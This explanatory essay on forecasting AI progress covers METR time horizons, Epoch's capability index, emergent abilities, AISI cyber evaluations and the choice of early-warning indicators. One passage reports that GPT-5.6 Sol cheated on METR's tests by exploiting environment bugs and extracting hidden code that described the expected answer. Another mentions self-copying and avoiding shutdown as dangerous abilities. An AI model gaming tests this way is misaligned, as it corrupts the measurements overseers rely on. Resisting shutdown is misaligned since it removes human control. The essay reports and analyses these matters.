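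Grace reports that 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. She treats this as an upper bound on the rate for technology in general, because the researchers had asked people to suggest sudden changes and had searched online for abrupt graphs. The comparison between kinds of measure is more informative, though the same selection affects it. Features of products, such as a ship's size, averaged two large jumps each, while all other measures, including overall performance and cost, averaged 0.3. A forecaster who wants fewer false alarms should therefore prefer a measure of what users ultimately want from the technology.

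Jumps often came with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump, though Grace calls this link a quick observation that needs checking. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose slowly from 1911, then went from about 30 kelvin to more than 90 within a year or so of the discovery of a new class of materials in 1986, and reached about 125 by 1988. The study included only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, and neither had a substantial jump.

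### The dispute over sudden abilities in AI

The same question about units arose when language models seemed to acquire abilities suddenly as they grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of examples. In arithmetic, several smaller versions of a model scored close to zero and a larger version scored far higher. If these jumps came from the models rather than the unit of measurement, nobody could forecast such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

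Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disputed the claim that language models gain "emergent" abilities suddenly as they grow in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many characters were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them with a stricter rule.

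Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its errors are independent. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^10. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the model would have a 50% chance of completing the task.

| Success at each step | Success at all ten steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
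| 80% | 11% | 3 |
| 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

From the second row to the third, success at each step rises by only 5 percentage points, but success at the whole task rises by 25, and the length of task the model can handle doubles. From the third row to the fourth, the gain at each step is even smaller, but the length rises fivefold. The same results therefore show slowing, fairly steady or explosive progress, depending on the column.

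Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching could disguise gradual improvement, so the two sides were closer than their papers' titles suggest. Later work supports parts of both positions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's success on a set of programming problems from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the computing power. It extrapolated the logarithm of the success rate, which turns the multiplied success rates of individual steps into a sum. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models performed at chance level until their general prediction error fell below a threshold. This happened even with scoring rules that gave partial credit, so scoring can't explain every case.

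Even a real threshold may be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability then appeared at a smaller model size. By tracking how that size shifted, they could in some cases predict an ability in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. This gives some warning, but not much, because the industry scales up quickly.

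The stricter score is often the one that matters in practice. A model that gets eight steps right is of little use to a company that wants an AI to complete a ten-step job without supervision, or to an attacker who needs every step to work. For early warning, however, the success rate at each step is the better indicator, because it has already reached 80% when the whole task still fails about nine times out of ten. A forecaster therefore needs both measures. The choice of scale matters just as much for summaries of many tests, such as METR's time horizon and Epoch's capability index, where equal increases in the score need not mean equal gains in what a model can do.

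## Whether AI progress has sped up since 2024

AI progress has been faster since 2024 than before on most summary measures of capability. Estimates of the speed-up range from no change to more than double the earlier rate. Many analysts link the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and which OpenAI first released in September 2024. Forecasters disagree about whether the faster pace is general, whether it comes from a single improvement in training whose gains will eventually run out, and how much it depends on the choice of dates and tests.

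### From task times to a trend

METR calculates its time horizon in three steps.

1. People with relevant skills complete a set of tasks, mostly in programming and AI research, and METR records how long they take. If nobody has timed a task, METR estimates its length.
2. An AI model attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates the model's success to the time a person needs.
3. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

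The curve in step 2 has the form

odds of success = (h/t)^k,

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is four hours and k is 1. The model then has even odds on a four-hour task, a one-in-three chance on an eight-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, or that an employer could leave it alone for half a day.

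### How the start date changes the answer

In January, METR (2026) published a revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. In this series Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes. The table shows that figure extrapolated one year ahead at each of the three doubling times METR reports.

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Horizon one year after Opus 4.5 |
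|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

Forecasts from the trend since 2019 and the trend since 2024 differ almost fivefold after only a year. The longer trend includes every model in the shorter one, so if growth sped up in 2024, the longer trend mixes the old pace with the new one and overstates the old pace. The shorter trend contains few models. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023 but none for the doubling time since 2024.

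The trend since 2024 also begins after a flat stretch. In the revised series, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes for the November 2023 version. A line from the March version to Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 151 days, compared with 116 days for a line from the November version.

This flat stretch appeared only when METR changed its tasks. On the old tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a 57% longer horizon than the March version. The revision lowered the estimates for both versions and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which cut the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it added them without a rigid selection rule. The speed-up also appears on the old tasks, where the doubling time was 109 days since 2024, compared with 196 days since 2019.

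METR later corrected an error in its model. The correction lowered recent time horizon estimates by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest of the three rates. If the correction grew from zero in early 2024 to 20% for Opus 4.5, it would lengthen the doubling time since 2024 from 89 days to about 93.

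Errors in the human task times could matter more. The revised series has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or longer, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If it overestimated the times for only the long tasks, the error would inflate the horizons of recent models but not older ones, which rarely succeed at long tasks. If the error doubled Opus 4.5's horizon and left GPT-4's unchanged, the true doubling time from November 2023 would be about 137 days instead of 116.

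### Measurements near the top of the test

METR can measure a model accurately only if the model fails a fair number of tasks. By February, METR (2026) described even its enlarged task set as nearly saturated. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, twice the estimate for the previous leader. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 11 months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. METR's David Rein warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

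Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If an estimate used only those five, with k set to 1, solving three of them instead of two would multiply a model's horizon by 2.25, so one lucky success would add more than three months of apparent progress.

Cheating made the problem worse in June, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate of its horizon ranges from 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures to over 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

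The low estimate implies a doubling time of about 200 days since Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 320 minutes seven months earlier. The high estimate implies a doubling time of less than 40 days. Results for the same model could therefore support either a return to the pace since 2019 or an acceleration far beyond the pace since 2024. METR considers none of the estimates reliable.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve and not worry about whether a model's true horizon is 12 or 16 hours. The advice is sound for a difference that small, which amounts to only five weeks of progress if the horizon doubles every 89 days. It fails when the true horizon could be anywhere from 11 to 270 hours, because the slope of a short trend depends heavily on its last few points.

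In November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities still improve exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models' judgement is weaker, but METR would need to test several generations of models on the same tasks to find out whether it has also improved more slowly.

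### Epoch's index and the bend of April 2024

METR's assessment of Anthropic used a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI explains that a single test usually becomes too easy within one to three years, so no single test can cover a long period. The index gives each model an ability θ and each test a difficulty b, and chooses the values that best fit

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

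where a measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took tests in common with each of them. Epoch then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

An analyst can find a break by trying every possible date, fitting one straight line before it and another after it, and keeping the date that leaves the smallest errors. Epoch AI places the break in the best ECI score in April 2024 and finds growth about 90% faster afterwards, rising from about 8 points a year to 15. In the same analysis, it finds a smaller acceleration in METR's series, of 40% in October 2024. An acceleration of 40% would shorten a doubling time of 196 days to 140, which is still much longer than the 89 days METR gets by starting a new trend in 2024.

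The size of the ECI's speed-up depends on its early scores. Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 but warns that values before 2023 are highly uncertain. If the earliest score were 4 points too high, a line from the corrected score to April 2024 would rise by 9.7 points a year instead of 8, and the speed-up would be about 55%. If the score were 4 points too low, the speed-up would be about 140%.

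April 2024 is also five months before the first reasoning models, which seems to rule them out as the cause. But a method that requires the two lines to meet will date a sudden jump too early. Suppose scores jumped by J points in September 2024 and then grew faster. If we extend the new line backwards, it meets the old one at

J / (new slope − old slope) years before the jump.

With slopes of 15 and 8 points per year, a jump of 3 points in September makes the two lines meet about five months earlier, in April. The April date is therefore compatible with a change that began when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI acknowledges that its method assumes a single break and real accelerations may be more continuous.

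### Eight curves, four measures

Epoch tested eight curves in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) to check whether a bend was the right shape. The curves included a straight line, a line that may bend once, an exponential, a hyperbola, and separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Epoch fitted each curve to data from about 2023 onwards for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from the coding test WeirdML V2.

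Epoch scored the curves on how well they predicted later data, to avoid favouring those with the most adjustable parameters. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a single model, or a tenth of the days in the record, would change which curve scored best.

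Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. Those curves are similar over the period with data but differ greatly over the next few years, because some rise steadily while the hyperbola goes to infinity.

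This test is harder than fitting a curve to the whole record, but the curve that did best still benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in mid-2024 had no reasoning models to fit a line to and no reason to separate them from other models. The result is therefore better evidence about what happened than about how early anyone could have detected it.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. The test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and gives it no outside tools. AI companies have recently relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that pass a check. Epoch suggests that this training has not focused on such restricted conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break might not show up in the series.

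### What a point on the index is worth

A growth rate on the ECI is harder to interpret than one for time horizons, because a point has no meaning outside the index. The choice of 130 and 150 as reference scores doesn't affect the ratio between the earlier and later slopes, since stretching the whole scale changes both by the same proportion. But the distances between models at different levels depend on the assumed shape of the curve. *General capability* compares this with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

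If a point low on the ECI represented 1.9 times as much improvement as a point high on it, the pace of 8 points before the bend would equal the pace of 15 after it. Conversions between other units show that a smooth change of scale can't easily produce a sharp corner, but the data are too sparse to distinguish a corner from a gradual curve.

Comparing different models with similar scores avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Where the two groups have similar scores, a point represents the same improvement for both, so the scale can't explain a difference in pace there. The leading score has also risen in a straight line over this period, which supports a lasting change to a faster pace but gives no sign that the pace is still increasing.

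### Cyberattack tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete without help. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially outperformed both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend.

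Such a large change in three months probably reflects more than faster progress. If both estimates start in late 2024, doubling every 8 months would give about 1.5 doublings by November 2025, and doubling every 4.7 months would give about 3.2 by February 2026. The extra 1.7 doublings would have to have happened in those three months. A few strong new models might explain that, but changing the period or the set of models could also shift the estimate. A forecaster should therefore not treat the two figures as the speeds of two successive periods.

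AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, which require many steps in the right order. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. Mythos Preview also completed an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. These results support the claim that the new models are much stronger, but two models are too few to establish a growth rate.

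Help Net Security reports that METR's doubling time for software tasks has been 4.2 months, or about 128 days, since late 2024. AISI took that figure from METR's 80% horizon, while the 89-day figure comes from the 50% horizon. The choice of success rate can therefore change the estimated doubling time almost as much as the choice of start date.

### A possible second break in October 2025

The 1.9-fold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, relative to the pace from March 2024 to October 2025, would be a second break in the trend. METR's evidence includes test scores from unreleased models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, says there were three, all stronger than anything the public had seen. Mowshowitz thinks these models rule out the view that Mythos was a one-time jump and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate, which someone could still argue from public models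 alone.

Unreleased models can also make a trend look steeper if analysts date them differently from released ones. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year and companies release each model three months after first using it. If analysts date the older models by release but the newest by first internal use, the newest score will be almost 4 points above the trend. Over a year, this would look like a 25% acceleration. This error alone could not make the rate appear to double, but every model in such a comparison still needs the same kind of date.

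METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed can plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations are very uncertain how to combine it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the published report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who is alarmed by the report's findings, also wants far more concrete evidence.

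OpenAI's figures show a smaller change. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that progress on the company's internal version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the choice of tests and models could easily account for the difference.

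### Comparing the evidence

The rates below use different units, but the ratio between the faster and slower pace allows a rough comparison.

| Series and comparison | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon, since 2019 and since 2024 | Doubling in 196.5 days | Doubling in 88.6 days | 2.2 |
| METR's horizon, one break in October 2024 | Before the break | After the break | 1.4 |
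| ECI, one break in April 2024 | 8 points a year | 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
| AISI's cyber tasks, estimates of November 2025 and February 2026 | Doubling in 8 months | Doubling in 4.7 months | 1.7 |
| WeirdML V2 | No break found | No break found | 1 |
| Anthropic's models, break in October 2025 | Before the break | After the break | 1.9 |
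| OpenAI's internal ECI since August 2025, against Epoch's ECI | 14 points a year | 16.4 points a year | 1.2 |

The main evidence for a real break in 2024 is that two series, built by different organisations from different tasks, both sped up that year. METR measures task length, while Epoch combines test scores into the ECI. METR's acceleration appears with both its old and its new tasks, and Epoch's remains when individual models are removed. Progress on the ECI has also stayed at the faster pace for two years, too long for one exceptional model to explain. However, the series are not independent, because both cover many of the same models, and companies train those models on similar kinds of problem.

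Reasoning models explain more of the pattern than a general acceleration does. They account for both the one-off jump and the steeper line, and the jump could explain why the trend seems to bend before these models appeared. They could also explain why WeirdML V2 shows no change, if its restricted conditions benefit less from the new training. Epoch cautions that several things changed within a few months: companies used more reinforcement learning, models produced written reasoning, and users gave them more computing power for each answer. The data can't separate these causes. Mathematics and programming gained from all of them because a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be much smaller in work where answers can't be checked quickly.

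If this explanation is right, the faster pace may not last. A company that uses little of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that share many times, but once the share is large, further growth has to come from more total computing power or better methods. An acceleration could last longer if AI systems help improve AI, but the 2024 acceleration is weak evidence of this because it began when AI systems could complete only short research tasks.

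The start date, the revised tasks, the small number of long tasks and the units of the ECI could considerably change the estimated size of the 2024 speed-up, but they do not easily explain why it appears in several series. They cast more doubt on claims about acceleration in 2026, because by then METR's estimates had reached the limits of its tasks and much of the evidence about Anthropic came from unreleased models.

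The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a different objection, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and so greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data support his claim about task length. According to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour research tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. Fitting the type of curve METR uses to each month's two rates, with three and six hours as rough midpoints, gives a 50% horizon of a little under an hour in March and somewhat over two hours in October.

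Two hours is far below the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Mythos Preview, but the implied doubling time is about five months, which falls between METR's trend since 2019 and its faster trend since 2024. This estimate is rough because it uses only two task lengths and two dates. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The success rates would understate progress if researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to choose tasks that suit AI.

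## How to choose indicators that give early warning

METR's time horizon gave clear measurements for a few years, but METR then ran short of long tasks just as forecasters wanted to know whether progress had sped up again. The choice of indicator therefore depends on how long it will keep giving clear measurements as well as how early it changes.

AI affects the economy through a chain of causes. Companies spend on chips and research, this produces more capable systems, businesses put those systems to use, and output changes. Indicators from the start of the chain move first, but any later step can fail. If each of the three steps has a 70% chance of passing a change on, about 34% of changes at the start reach output. Data-centre spending therefore tends to give more notice than revenue, but also more false alarms.

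Notice is useful only if it leaves time to act:

useful warning = lead − time to recognise the change − time to respond.

Suppose AI revenue speeds up four years before total output, forecasters take two years to agree that the change is real, and a government then takes 18 months to pass a law. The law would pass only six months before total output speeds up. Economists took longer than two years to recognise the American productivity changes of the 1970s and 1990s, so even a four-year lead may be too short. Noise delays recognition, so a less noisy series with a shorter lead can give more useful warning.

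An indicator with an upper limit also expires. While it grows exponentially, the time it has left is

doubling time × log₂(limit / current value).

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August, so its share can double less than twice before reaching 100%. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to double almost ten times to equal world output. Growth in Claude's share has to slow soon whatever happens to AI, so a slowdown in that share will be weak evidence that progress is stalling.

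People can also spoil an indicator by paying attention to it. In an interview summarised in Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks*, Cotra points out that AI companies choose when to announce test scores, usually at a product launch. A company could keep its best model secret and sell products only slightly better than its rivals'. She suggests that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, which would stop them from choosing the date.

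### Measuring how much a signal is worth

A dramatic signal can be a poor indicator if it hardly ever appears. A fairer comparison counts what a forecaster learns when the indicator stays silent as well as when it fires. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 1 bit at even odds and zero when the answer is certain. The expected information from an indicator is the entropy before looking at it minus the average entropy afterwards.

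Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 20% chance by some date, so the entropy is 0.722 bits. Indicator A has a 30% chance of firing and would raise the probability to 50%. Indicator B has a 5% chance of firing and would raise it to 90%. The probabilities after firing and after silence must average out to the original 20%, which fixes the probability after silence:

- For A, it is (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.50) / 0.70, or 7.1%.
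- For B, it is (0.20 − 0.05 × 0.90) / 0.95, or 16.3%.

| | Indicator A | Indicator B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy if it fires | 1.000 | 0.469 |
| Entropy if it stays silent | 0.371 | 0.642 |
| Average entropy afterwards | 0.3 × 1.000 + 0.7 × 0.371 = 0.560 | 0.05 × 0.469 + 0.95 × 0.642 = 0.633 |
| Expected information | 0.722 − 0.560 = 0.16 bits | 0.722 − 0.633 = 0.09 bits |

A is worth almost twice as much as B. The forecaster is less certain after A fires than before, because the probability rises to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest. A's value comes from the cases in which it doesn't fire, when the probability falls by nearly two-thirds. A also fires in 75% of the cases in which transformative AI is coming (0.15 out of 0.20), compared with only 22.5% for B.

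Bits don't measure the consequences of mistakes. Suppose a precaution would prevent the whole loss from an unprepared arrival of transformative AI, and costs some fraction of that loss. The precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of arrival exceeds that fraction. The table gives the average saving from using each indicator, as a percentage of the loss, compared with deciding on the 20% prior alone.

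| Cost of the precaution | Saving from A | Saving from B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the loss | 2.0% | 0 |
| 30% of the loss | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| 60% of the loss | 0 | 1.5% |

If the precaution costs 10% of the loss, the forecaster would take it without an indicator, and only the absence of an alarm from A lowers the risk enough to make it unnecessary. At 60%, only an alarm from B raises the risk enough to justify the precaution. A is the better choice when the cost is between 7% and 42% of the loss, and B is better between 42% and 90%. A regulator deciding whether to order extra safety tests can therefore use a noisy indicator, but a government deciding whether to halt all AI training needs one that rarely gives a false alarm.

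### Asking forecasters what would change their minds

Nobody knows these probabilities for real indicators, but researchers can ask forecasters to estimate them. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, reports such estimates for human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000. A conditional tree shows how the probability of a target event changes if each of several earlier events happens.

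1. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records. Each interviewee named events that were at least 10% likely and would considerably change their estimate of the risk.
2. A team turned these ideas into 75 questions with exact criteria. For example, one part of a question on loss of control asks whether AI systems will freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year.
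3. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.
4. The researchers ranked the questions by the share of uncertainty about extinction that each answer would remove on average.

They then compared 13 of the questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even so, the best new question removed only 6.3% of the uncertainty, compared with 22% for indicator A. The best popular question removed less than 0.3%.

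The most informative question was whether AI will cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response will be ineffective. It is also one of the worst for early warning, because a positive answer comes only after a catastrophe. The information measure doesn't account for how early an indicator gives warning, so forecasters need to set a minimum lead time before ranking indicators. Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, came third at 1.7%. This supports watching AI revenue, but the exact order means little because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were snap judgements made in a minute or less. The estimates also reflect how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they actually do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking this from 2030.

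If sceptics and concerned experts disagreed mainly about the next few years, a good indicator would eventually reduce their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that tested this with 11 people from each side. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and change their views most.

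One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Questions about AI's near-term economic effects were not strong candidates, which fits poorly with the other study's high ranking of revenue.

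The groups expected similar things in the long run, and both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Evidence from before 2030 can do little to settle a 405-year disagreement. It may help more with forecasts of transformative AI, which needn't involve a catastrophe and which many people expect much sooner than 2450.

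### Real interest rates as a test case

Bond markets look promising by most of these criteria. Prices respond within minutes, large markets are expensive to manipulate, and investors lose money when they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that an approaching transformation should show up in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. With fewer people willing to lend, interest rates rise. In the standard theory,

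real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly risk of extinction + γ × expected growth,

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. Share prices are harder to interpret, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might raise their value.

In an earlier forum post, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or investors were badly wrong. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered it normal by longer historical standards. He was looking for signs of growth near 30% a year and said an expected rise in growth to 5% would be hard to detect.

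Low rates are stronger evidence against confidence in transformative AI than against a modest chance of it. Suppose growth might jump from 2% to 30% a year 15 years from now, and γ is 1. By year 30, people would be about 38 times as rich as they would have been without the jump, so a dollar repaid then would be worth a 38th as much to them. If investors give the jump a probability q, the yield on a 30-year bond rises by

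−ln(1 − q + q/38) / 30.

Certainty would add 12 percentage points to long-term rates, and a 50% chance would add 2.2 points. A 10% chance would add only 0.34 points, because the bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases. A rise that small would be easy to miss, since long-term rates have risen by more than three points since the pandemic. Halperin attributes that increase mainly to monetary policy.

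The level of bond yields depends on many things besides AI, but changes in yields around AI news may be easier to interpret. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

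So investors do seem to react, but in the opposite direction from what Chow and colleagues predict. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI might shift wealth to people who save a lot, which would increase demand for safe bonds. It might also improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer.

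*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the analysis in the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper to 47 models, including 23 that anyone can download and modify. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the effect across all 47 was close to zero. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later. Andrews and Farboodi report that their result still holds when they add Meta and DeepSeek, two companies known for open models, but the disagreement shows that the estimated effect depends heavily on which releases count as news.

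Theory doesn't settle which way interest rates will move either. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) modelled a world in which wealthier households will control more AI labour, and found that interest rates rise before AI arrives. In his later model, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. In *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, Decker (2025) adds that new goods, which make output hard to measure, may also affect saving. If future goods are much better, a dollar will buy more satisfaction later, so people may save more now.

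An indicator that could move either way carries little information. Suppose real rates would rise in 60% of cases where transformative AI is coming and in 40% of cases where it isn't. With a prior of 20%, a rise lifts the probability of transformative AI to 27%, and no rise lowers it to 14%. Rates therefore provide about 0.02 bits of expected information, roughly a ninth of what indicator A provides. They are still worth checking, since they take almost no effort to follow and a rise of several points without higher inflation would need explaining. But a forecaster shouldn't treat low rates as strong evidence against transformative AI.

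### Why productivity can fall before it rises

Productivity growth is a less safe indicator than it seems, because measured productivity may fall first even if machines that replace labour should eventually raise output per hour. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve. As *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarises their argument, a general-purpose technology can require large investments in organisation and other intangible capital before measured gains appear, and the statistics initially miss those investments.

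A firm might have 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. If it assigns five of them to redesign its work around AI, it sells 95 units a day with the same staff, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. The five employees are producing a better way of working, which is valuable, but the national accounts don't record it as output. If the firm later sells 120 units a day with 100 employees, statisticians will overstate productivity growth, because they never counted the better way of working as capital.

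For the economy as a whole,

measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly rise in unmeasured investment as a share of output.

If that share rises from zero to 5% over five years, it lowers measured growth by about one percentage point a year. An AI boom that added one point a year would not show up in measured growth during those five years. Once the share stops rising, measured output is still 5% too low, but measured growth is accurate again. When firms finish reorganising and the share falls, measured growth exceeds true growth.

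The neutral productivity readings from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab could mean that AI has done little, or that its gains are roughly offset by the money and staff time spent adopting it. A fall in productivity isn't a reliable sign of progress either, because productivity will also fall at firms that waste money on AI. Forecasters can try to distinguish these cases by checking how much staff time goes into retraining and redesign, and whether productivity has begun to recover at firms that adopted AI early.

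Controlled trials can detect gains from AI sooner, since they compare similar work with and without it. Mogensen and Stockton report that a 2025 METR trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. A later METR trial suggested that AI sped developers up, though problems with its method limit confidence in the result. Developers may have needed time to learn to use AI, but better models could also explain the change. Cotra wants many more such trials, including some that AI companies run when they introduce new tools internally.

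### Published lists of signs

In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (2025), the technology writer Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest futures he found plausible and listed leading indicators that would tell them apart. In the slow future, AI does well only on self-contained tasks with clear answers. People remain the bottleneck in other work, and by 2035 AI is about as much a part of daily life as the smartphone. In the fast future, companies extend the training methods used for such tasks to messier work, and AI could replace people in most of the economy as early as around the end of 2028.

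Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted outsiders would see it. He therefore listed signs the public can observe, such as harder tests, agents working on long tasks, growing data-centre spending and at least one fundamental breakthrough a year. If the fast future was coming, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026.

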